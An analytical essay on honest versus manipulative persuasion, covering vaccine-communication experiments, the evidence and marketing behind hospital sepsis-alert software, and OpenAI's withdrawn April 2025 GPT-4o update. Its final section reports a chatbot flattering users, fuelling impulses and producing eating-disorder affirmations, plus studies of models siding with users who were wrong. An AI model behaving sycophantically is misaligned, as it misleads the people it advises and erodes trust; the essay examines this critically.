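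Many ethicists would call most campaigns persuasion. In 1986 the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished persuasion, which appeals to a person's reason, from manipulation and from coercion, which uses threats. On their account, persuasion leaves people's autonomy intact. Government health campaigns, which Faden wrote about the following year, can mix these kinds of influence. An advert that gives the death rate among smokers persuades, while one that relies on a frightened child's face may manipulate. In *The use of persuasion in public health communication* (2012), Rossi and Yudell reviewed the objections to persuasion and concluded that it is a problem in some circumstances but not intrinsically.

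Rebecca Brown, of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, thinks this defence covers less than it seems to. In *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (2025), she argues that it depends on a definition of persuasion that excludes much of what campaigns do. Campaigns often steer people while appearing only to inform them. Suppose that 100 in 10,000 unvaccinated people catch a disease, compared with 5 in 10,000 vaccinated people, and that the vaccine causes a side effect in 1 person in 1,000. Campaigners could truthfully write in a leaflet that the vaccine cuts the risk by 95 per cent and that 1 person in 1,000 has a side effect. In the same units, the vaccine prevents 95 infections per 10,000 people and causes 10 side effects. The vaccine may still be worth having, but the leaflet makes its benefit look larger relative to its harm than it is. Readers who take the leaflet for a fact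 sheet have no reason to check. Brown argues that such messages break the norms of honest communication and so threaten trust more widely. She doesn't conclude that persuasion is generally wrong.

The most practical guidance comes from Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked for a health authority, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. In *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, they argue that persuasion is easier to justify when the evidence is more certain, the risk is greater and the behaviour affects other people more. The benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine clearly outweigh its harms, so an honest account of the evidence will persuade many parents. With breast cancer screening, the balance is unclear for some women, so a leaflet that aims to raise attendance will differ a lot from one that helps a woman decide.

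An authority should also try to persuade people only if it is confident that most well-informed people would agree with its reasons for doing so. Officials could easily abuse this condition by counting only those who agree with them as well informed. They could test whether the condition is met by giving a random sample of the public the full evidence and asking whether those people would support the campaign.

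Oxman and colleagues also set out principles for the campaign itself. The authority should base it on the best available evidence, involve the people affected, and keep the message in proportion to the risk. It should test the message on its intended audience, admit important uncertainties, and publish its reasons for choosing to persuade. An emergency can justify persuading people despite uncertainty, but not hiding the uncertainty from them. The authority also must not withhold information about a well-documented serious side effect, which Oxman and colleagues consider manipulative even if the vaccine's benefits are far greater.

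An advertising campaign in the United States shows how much people can disagree about applying these principles. Masks were compulsory in most public places, but only 66 per cent of residents said they always wore one, so the campaign compared masks to helmets and seatbelts. A survey had shown that this comparison worked. The comparison gave people no evidence about masks, but it explained the purpose of the rule in terms they already accepted.

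### How openness affects acceptance and trust

People called for openness about COVID-19 vaccines for different reasons. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some expected it to increase vaccination, some wanted to protect trust in science, and others thought the public was simply owed the information. An authority that is open about a vaccine's drawbacks may achieve one of these aims while undermining another.

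In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues describe experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some participants read open messages with neutral or positive facts about a vaccine, others read open messages about its negative features, and the rest read vague reassurance that played those features down.

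Open messages with neutral or positive facts increased support for vaccination. Open messages about drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust, increased belief in conspiracy theories and did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* states that vagueness lowered acceptance. The claim in the paper's abstract is only that vagueness did not raise acceptance.

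An authority can't freely choose between the two open messages, because the facts about the vaccine determine which one is honest. In 2021 doctors linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to rare but potentially fatal blood clots, and officials had to decide whether to say so clearly. The experiments suggest that a vague answer would have reduced trust in them without increasing vaccination. Officials could also have listed only the vaccine's good points. That would probably have raised acceptance until somebody reported the omission, because readers can't tell a selective list from a complete one.

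In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 UK adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, then gave everyone conflicting information. People who had read the confident announcement lost more of their trust in the government, and their intention to be vaccinated fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation. They didn't necessarily end up less willing to be vaccinated than the others, since the confident announcement may have made them more willing at first.

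Petersen argues that openness is the better policy even when it lowers vaccine acceptance, because the hesitancy it creates is "reason-based". Someone who worries about blood clots can compare their frequency with the danger of COVID-19, while someone who suspects a cover-up has little reason to believe either figure. This is plausible, but addressing people's concerns takes time, and they may catch the disease while they hesitate. The claim about long-term trust is also a prediction, since the experiments did not follow people into another health crisis.

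Openness may often do little to reduce trust. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service website with a balanced one. The balanced message presented vaccination as the reader's choice, gave trial results and the frequency of common side effects, and corrected false claims about DNA and fertility. It also said that nobody knew how long immunity lasted. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated UK adults each read one of the messages. On a seven-point scale, they rated the persuasive information 5.28 for trustworthiness and the balanced information 5.39, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' intentions to be vaccinated did not differ significantly either.

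People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one, and it made them less angry. Only the most enthusiastic 14 per cent trusted the persuasive version slightly more. Campaigners want to reach the doubters, so this strongly favours balance. But even the persuasive message included the risk of serious side effects, such as blood clots, in extremely rare cases. The experiment compared two fairly honest messages, so it can't show what would happen if an authority concealed a risk.

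Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,034 people, this time about a proposed nuclear power station. People who read the persuasive text supported the power station more than those who read the balanced one, but trusted the information less (4.70 compared with 4.92). The researchers had not asked about support beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it.

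Honesty can also reduce trust when the evidence is weak. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less willing to wear the protection, than people who read that it was of high quality. That is a sensible response to weak evidence. But Kerr and colleagues cite research in which people also trusted claims labelled as low quality less than claims with no label. An authority with weak evidence can therefore keep more trust by not mentioning the quality of that evidence, which is a good reason to require honesty rather than let campaigners treat it as an optional tactic.

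People cannot always recognise a more honest message. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and most of that group complained that the information was incomprehensible or left out key facts. Yet when participants ranked sample messages, they considered one that gave only the relative benefit as trustworthy as one that gave benefits and harms in absolute numbers. The finding about scepticism is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because participants were explaining their own change of mind from memory.

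### Honest and exaggerated uncertainty

A related experiment from 2026 seems at first to contradict Petersen's. Until November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that studies show "no link" between vaccines and autism. The agency then replaced this with a statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence (Medical Economics, 2025), although a large body of research has found no link. According to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025), most of the public was uncertain whether vaccines cause autism, so the official wording could easily influence them.

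Böhm, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, tested the change with 2,989 American adults. According to LISAvienna's summary, people who read the new text thought side effects more likely, were less sure that vaccines were safe, were less inclined to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. In Petersen's experiments, by contrast, people who read about a vaccine's drawbacks trusted the authorities more.

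The experiments differ in several ways, so they cannot show exactly why trust moved in opposite directions. But disclosing a real drawback differs importantly from casting doubt on a well-supported finding. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers behind the CDC experiment, told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that authorities should openly document new messages and align them with existing evidence. The researchers accept openness about uncertainty, but they want authorities to communicate it in proportion and in the context of all that is known.

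Scientific American reported a poll of about 2,200 adults, taken in March and April 2026, in which 34 per cent of Democrats said they somewhat trusted the CDC's recommendations, down from 92 per cent in 2025. The figure fell from 77 to 47 per cent among independents and rose from 63 to 67 per cent among Republicans. Partisanship probably explains some of these shifts. But people who trusted the agency because of its scientific record had good reason to reconsider when it departed from the science. If they hadn't noticed the change, the trust that earlier staff had earned would have made the agency's new text more harmful.

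### Comparing vaccines with AI tools

Several of the conditions for health campaigns apply to AI tools with little change. A hospital that promotes a diagnostic program should match the strength of its message to the stakes, so it can press doctors harder about possible strokes than about untidy notes. It should test the message on some of its doctors first. It should also be honest about uncertainty, and a standard warning that AI can make mistakes is not enough. If the program is reliable for adults but poor for small children, the same warning for both overstates the uncertainty for adults and understates it for children.

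People who refuse vaccination may infect others, which is one of the strongest reasons for persuading them. Someone who ignores an AI system's advice about her own savings usually harms only herself, so a designer who wants to protect her should give her the evidence and let her choose. The case for persuasion is stronger with clinicians, because a clinician who rejects an AI system's advice can injure a patient. But a clinician can also injure a patient by accepting bad advice, whereas accepting a vaccine rarely endangers anyone else. The patient's interest therefore supports persuading clinicians to follow the advice only where the hospital has shown that doing so leads to better decisions.

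The evidence also has to be more recent and more specific. Regulators approve vaccines for stated uses after large trials, and health agencies keep checking their safety afterwards. NZ Doctor describes studies that compare the observed number of hospital admissions with the expected number. Vendors of AI tools often change the underlying model after release, sometimes without a new trial. The contrast isn't absolute, since manufacturers update flu vaccines regularly and regulators clear some medical AI for particular uses. But a hospital, like Penda, can't count on old evidence once the model changes, so it should pause its campaign until it has tested the new version on its own cases. It can also compare observed with expected numbers, as the vaccine studies do. If its tests led it to expect about 20 missed fractures a month and follow-up scans reveal 35, it should look for the cause before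 asking doctors to rely on the program more.

Health agencies usually earn nothing from another vaccination, while vendors often earn more when people use their systems more. The Robert Koch Institute's *Truth sandwich on the topic of communication* says that vaccine communication in Germany devotes more space to benefits than to risks because an expert committee recommends only vaccines whose benefits substantially outweigh their risks, so the balance is already clear when the public hears about them. A vendor that mainly describes its product's benefits can't use this defence unless somebody independent has judged that those benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

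But public agencies can exaggerate even without a profit motive. Petersen points out that politicians who want to end a pandemic quickly may be tempted to play down a vaccine's drawbacks. Oxman and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration required the producers of the influenza drugs Relenza and Tamiflu to state that nobody had proved the drugs reduced complications, while the CDC could claim that they did and that they saved lives.

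Public accountability should therefore be stricter for AI tools than for vaccines. A vendor is like a vaccine manufacturer, and few people would want a manufacturer to run a national vaccination campaign based on its own unpublished data. The hospital is more like a health authority, but it may have spent a lot on the program and want to justify the expense. It should publish its reasons for promoting the program, including any payments that depend on use. Independent reviewers, whom Penda also needed for its alerts, should decide whether most well-informed users would accept those reasons.

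The main limit of the analogy is how often people have to decide. People decide about vaccination only occasionally, and for a well-established vaccine the same answer is right for nearly everyone. Suppose a campaign persuades 1,000 people who would have refused, and vaccination is the better choice for 990 of them. A nurse can find most of the other ten by asking about allergies and previous reactions. Now suppose a hospital's campaign makes doctors accept 1,000 AI recommendations that they would have rejected, and 700 of those are right. The campaign has corrected 700 decisions and introduced 300 errors. No short list of questions will identify the 300, since the vendor could build any such list into the program.

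A hospital can therefore seldom tell doctors to accept the program's advice the way a health authority tells people to get vaccinated. It can more safely require them to read every urgent warning, as at Penda, which is worth doing even if the warning turns out to be wrong. Doctors also make decisions often, so those who regularly learn what was wrong with their patients can compare the program's advice with the outcomes and find out whether the hospital oversold it. Vaccinated people can't check in this way, because nobody can see the infection that a vaccine prevented.

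## Hospital sepsis alerts and the incentives of their sellers

Hospitals hear about medical AI largely from the companies that make it. One of them, Epic Systems, sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use, and it has paid hospitals that adopted its algorithms. One of these algorithms warns staff when a patient may be developing *sepsis*, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. A reliable warning could save lives by allowing earlier treatment.

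### What the accuracy figures measure

Sepsis software calculates a risk score from a patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic's software does this every 15 minutes. Suppose 70 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software raises alerts for 150 patients, of whom 42 have it. Its *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis patients it catches, is 42 out of 70, or 60 per cent. Its *alert rate* is 150 out of 1,000, or 15 per cent. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerted patients who have sepsis, is 42 out of 150, or 28 per cent. A lower threshold might catch 56 of the 70 but raise alerts for 350 patients, only 16 per cent of whom would have sepsis.

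The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and two without it score 5 and 2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a nurse can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

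An alert may also count as correct in the statistics without helping anyone if it arrives after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers called their study the first independent validation of the model.

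At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis patients (1,709), yet raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. Only 12 per cent of the alerted patients had sepsis, and doctors had given most of those with sepsis antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whose antibiotics were late, so staff would have had to check about 38 alerted patients to find one such case.

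Epic's reply, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, was about the alert threshold. But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range, and no threshold would have changed the AUC. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts and missed even more patients.

Later work suggests that part of the model's apparent skill came from picking up on doctors' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, the model's score fell from 87 to 53 per cent when researchers counted only predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model's inputs included antibiotic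 orders, so it could raise a patient's risk score because a doctor already suspected an infection.

Accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's published range may therefore have been accurate for some hospitals and badly misleading for others.

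### Payments for adoption

In July 2021, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the investigation. In 2017, Epic began an "honor roll" programme that could pay hospitals hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for adopting its algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Employees of several large health systems told STAT that the sepsis model often missed cases and raised false alarms. Some hospitals said the model helped patients after they had spent at least a year refining it.

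Epic replied that it didn't charge for the sepsis model and that the programme was voluntary. Hospitals in the programme had to use a sepsis prediction model, but it could be another company's or their own. Epic also said that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22 per cent at Prisma Health and by 7 per cent at Yale after they introduced its model.

The reply makes the payments look less like a bribe, since a hospital could collect the money while using a competitor's model. But Epic's model came free with records software the hospital already had, so most hospitals would find it the easiest way to qualify. Epic also described the requirement as using a model, without mentioning how well the model had to work. Glenn Cohen, a health law scholar at Harvard, told STAT that Epic could boast about how many hospitals had adopted its algorithms, but that the number means less if Epic paid for the adoption.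 A hospital that trusts a model because it is widely adopted is relying on adoption that the seller has partly paid for.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own past patients, and Epic says it fixed several problems with the earlier method. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They also scored the same patients with the first version, and set each model's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

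| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, and it remained useful when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. At Michigan, the model had no usable prediction for 30 per cent of sepsis patients, because they met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and before a routine blood count was available.

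Even a good AUC for the second version can depend on how researchers calculate it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives 0.86 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. The second figure is closer to what a nurse needs when deciding whether to act on a score.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new alerts reduced deaths.

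### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, and a company called Bayesian Health sells it. On clinicians' advice, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives results from five hospitals over two years. The system caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases with about 7 alerts per 100 patient visits. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89 per cent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of those they judged. Staff at one large health system that used Epic's model acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts in 2023.

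In 2022, Adams and colleagues compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the results for 6,877 patients. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. This implies about 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18.

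This doesn't prove that responding promptly saved anyone, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond promptly or late. The Johns Hopkins team found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for sepsis patients whose illness was complex or unusual, and such patients may be more likely to die however quickly clinicians respond. Suppose that 10 per cent of 1,000 typical patients and 25 per cent of 1,000 complex ones die, whether or not the response is prompt. If clinicians respond promptly to 800 of the typical patients and 400 of the complex ones, 15 per cent of the patients with a prompt response will die, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

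Adams and colleagues' adjustment should have removed some of this bias, but it could account only for recorded differences. A ward with enough nurses may answer alerts faster and also give better care in other ways. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. The benefit is plausible, since an alert could save lives by prompting earlier antibiotics, but its size is uncertain.

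Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, had a financial interest in the results because a licence agreement with Bayesian Health entitles them to a share of revenue. The company announced the studies as "showing patient lives saved", according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *Bayesian Health and Johns Hopkins University announce results*, but the studies could not establish this. It also described the 89 per cent figure as "high provider adoption", although the figure includes every alert that a clinician examined and rejected. The 2026 commentary further overstates the evidence by calling the mortality study a trial.

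The case for a campaign telling staff to "trust the alert" would therefore have been stronger for TREWS than for Michigan's system. If the campaign led Michigan's staff to check 100 more alerted patients, about 12 would have had sepsis, and only about three would have been patients whom doctors were slow to treat. With TREWS, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 of every 100 alerts they judged. Both figures probably overstate the benefit of such a campaign, since the alerts that staff ignore are likely to be worse than average, and clinicians may have confirmed some cases because of the alert. But the gap is large, and the same campaign could have been run with either system.

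At the TREWS hospitals, a campaign would also have had a more precise aim, which was to get clinicians to look at alerts sooner. They judged most alerts eventually, but only 53 per cent within an hour. They could have looked sooner without agreeing with the system more often.

### Good advice on average, poor advice in hard cases

Sepsis alerts tell clinicians whom to examine. Other systems recommend treatment, such as how much fluid to give and whether to add *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that finds the 100 past cases most like the current patient's and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died. They estimated that for 6,928 past patients, the model's advice would have worked better overall than the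 treating doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared when many organ systems were abnormal or the plausible treatments differed widely.

The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, with AI advice on all but one. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating for that case.

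| Advice shown | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice made physicians do significantly better or worse than no advice, but physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The less prescriptive forms seem to have confused or distracted physicians, though the researchers had expected them to protect against bad advice. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, physicians became less likely to choose it.

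Physicians who saw a single recommendation often used it without following it exactly. They chose the recommended plan in 27 per cent of decisions, compared with 8 per cent of unaided decisions. The increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. But when the advice was poor, many chose a plan one step away, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressors. These plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. Some physicians said the recommendation made them reconsider the case.

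A seller who tracked how often physicians accepted this system's advice would find a rate of 27 per cent and might conclude that they trusted it too little. If a campaign had then persuaded them to accept every recommendation, their share of optimal choices would have fallen from 56 to 32 per cent. The seller could still have defended the campaign by saying, truthfully, that the model beat doctors on average. The experiment covered only six cases, which the researchers chose because they were hard, so the same campaign might help ordinary patients. A hospital needs to know for which patients the model does better than doctors.

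### Who gains from adoption and who bears the errors

A vendor can gain from adoption even when it gives an algorithm away, because the algorithm may make a hospital less likely to change its records software, or may give the sales team an impressive number. A vendor can also gain when it helps produce the evidence, as OpenAI did at Penda.

A hospital has its own reasons to want staff to follow the system. If it has bought a tool, it wants a return on the purchase, and managers may hope the tool will let each doctor see more patients. Federal agencies judge American hospitals on their sepsis rates, so a sepsis programme also helps a hospital show that it is addressing the problem. An adoption payment adds another motive without improving the alerts.

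Clinicians and patients bear most of the consequences of the errors. In the Michigan test, 6,128 of the alerted hospitalisations involved no sepsis. If staff had spent ten minutes checking each one, they would have used about 1,000 hours in less than a year. The adoption payment would not have gone to the nurses who did that work. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how Michigan paused the alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 after nurses said there were too many. A patient may receive antibiotics she doesn't need, or wait longer because her nurse is checking a false alarm for someone else. A nurse who ignores an alert after seven false ones may have to justify that decision if the patient dies.

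These interests don't always conflict. A vendor whose product harms patients can lose customers, and Epic rebuilt its model. But several years passed between the first release and the replacement. A hospital that never tests its alerts may also not notice the harm, because some patients with sepsis die even in hospitals with good alerts.

Sellers may also publish accuracy figures that buyers can't check. Several Texas hospitals used AI software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained a serious fabrication. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain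 how it defined and calculated any such figure in future marketing.

Hospital staff would have had little chance of discovering the problem themselves. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised maximum, a doctor who carefully checked 1,000 summaries would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no serious errors. To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, staff would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no serious errors.

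### When a paid promoter is right

Hospitals also can't simply ignore sellers, because such figures are hard to check. A vendor may be the only organisation with enough data to measure rare errors or compare results across hospitals. Epic developed its first sepsis model with data from 405,000 patient visits, far more than most hospitals could collect alone.

Epic's figures for the second version also held up. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Someone who dismissed the new figures because Epic had been wrong before would have underestimated a better model.

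Even the first version has some favourable evidence. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients. The researchers randomly chose which patients' warnings staff in an emergency department would see, and the warnings went to a pharmacist as well as the doctors. The much-criticised Epic model therefore has randomised evidence of a benefit in one setting, while the main mortality result for the more admired TREWS is observational. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help if it gets a pharmacist to prepare antibiotics sooner. The study supports using the model in that way in that department, but not telling nurses throughout a hospital to trust it.

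Like some of Penda's staff, Saria has helped publish unwelcome results despite her financial interest. She co-authored the study in which sepsis treatment advice was poor in complex cases.

### Making the promotion credible

Hospitals should disclose any payments for adoption, but disclosure only gives staff a reason to be suspicious. Staff also need results they can use to judge whether a particular alert is accurate, since a nurse who discounts a good alert because of a payment may harm her patient.

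Those results should include how the testers defined sepsis, which version of the model they tested, and whether they counted predictions made after a doctor had begun treatment. Without the version, a hospital still using Epic's first model could reassure its staff with results from the second. The vendor should report results from the hospitals where the model performed worst as well as the average, since a buyer can't know in advance which hospitals it will resemble.

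A hospital can then run the software silently on its own patients while people with no stake in the sale count the cases it catches, the cases it misses and the false alarms. This can be hard in a hospital that already depends on an older alert. Wong and colleagues could not run both models silently because their hospitals needed a working alert throughout, so they calculated one model's scores in the background while the other raised the alerts. Other hospitals in that position can do the same.

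To find out whether the alerts help patients, the hospital would have to show them for a random group of patients and compare outcomes with the rest. If showing alerts lowered mortality from about 18 to 14 per cent, the difference associated with a prompt response in the TREWS study, a trial with about 3,900 sepsis patients would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is fewer than the 6,877 patients Adams and colleagues studied. The true effect of showing alerts is probably smaller, because clinicians won't respond to all of them, so the trial might need more patients, from several hospitals.

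Vendors could pay for such tests without choosing the testers or controlling publication. Epic's programme could have offered the same $1 million to any hospital that tested a sepsis model on its own patients and published the result, whether or not the hospital later used the model.

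## ChatGPT's 2025 update and training for user approval

Epic decided to pay hospitals for adopting its algorithms, but a company can also raise trust in a product without anyone deciding to, if it trains the product to give answers users approve of. Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a language model's tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate its users.

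The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, credited to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

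### How approval became a reward

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, the company described the mechanism in more detail.

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

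Suppose a user plans to leave her job on impulse, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the honest reply 8 points and the flattering one 5, while users would give them 6 and 9. If OpenAI adds the users' ratings at a weight of 0.8, the honest reply scores 12.8 and the flattering one 12.2, so training still favours the honest reply. Now suppose the chatbot also learns to remember details about its users, which makes its flattery more personal and raises their rating of it to 10. The flattering reply then scores 13.0, so training favours it, which neither change would have caused alone.

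These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's account is similar. The update combined the new signal with changes to memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the users' ratings contributed.

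Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI says such feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both points seem right. A thumbs-down on code that doesn't run is good evidence of a fault, but a thumbs-up on advice about a quarrel may show only that the user enjoyed reading it.

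### Why the tests looked good

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version.

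The A/B test could hardly have detected the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result. If people approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both the training and the test.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable figures and launched the model because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

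### Advice that takes the user's side

OpenAI published no measurements of how the update affected people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of sycophancy experimentally in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 2,000 posts whose writers a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

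On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48 per cent more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the paper's chart shows it as a difference from a human rate of 39 per cent. The models' rate would then be about 87 per cent. But that rate excludes answers that took no clear position, which made up about seven in ten of a typical model's answers.

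The researchers then ran three experiments, one more than in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them wrong. They read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, people chatted with an AI system about a real conflict of their own. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers on seven-point scales were when the AI took their side.

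| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
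| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the sycophantic one.

In the imagined conflicts, participants trusted the sycophantic model more, even though its advice was worse by the community's standard. Agreement with the user can therefore be more misleading than a cue unrelated to the quality of the advice, because it can raise trust as the advice gets worse. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

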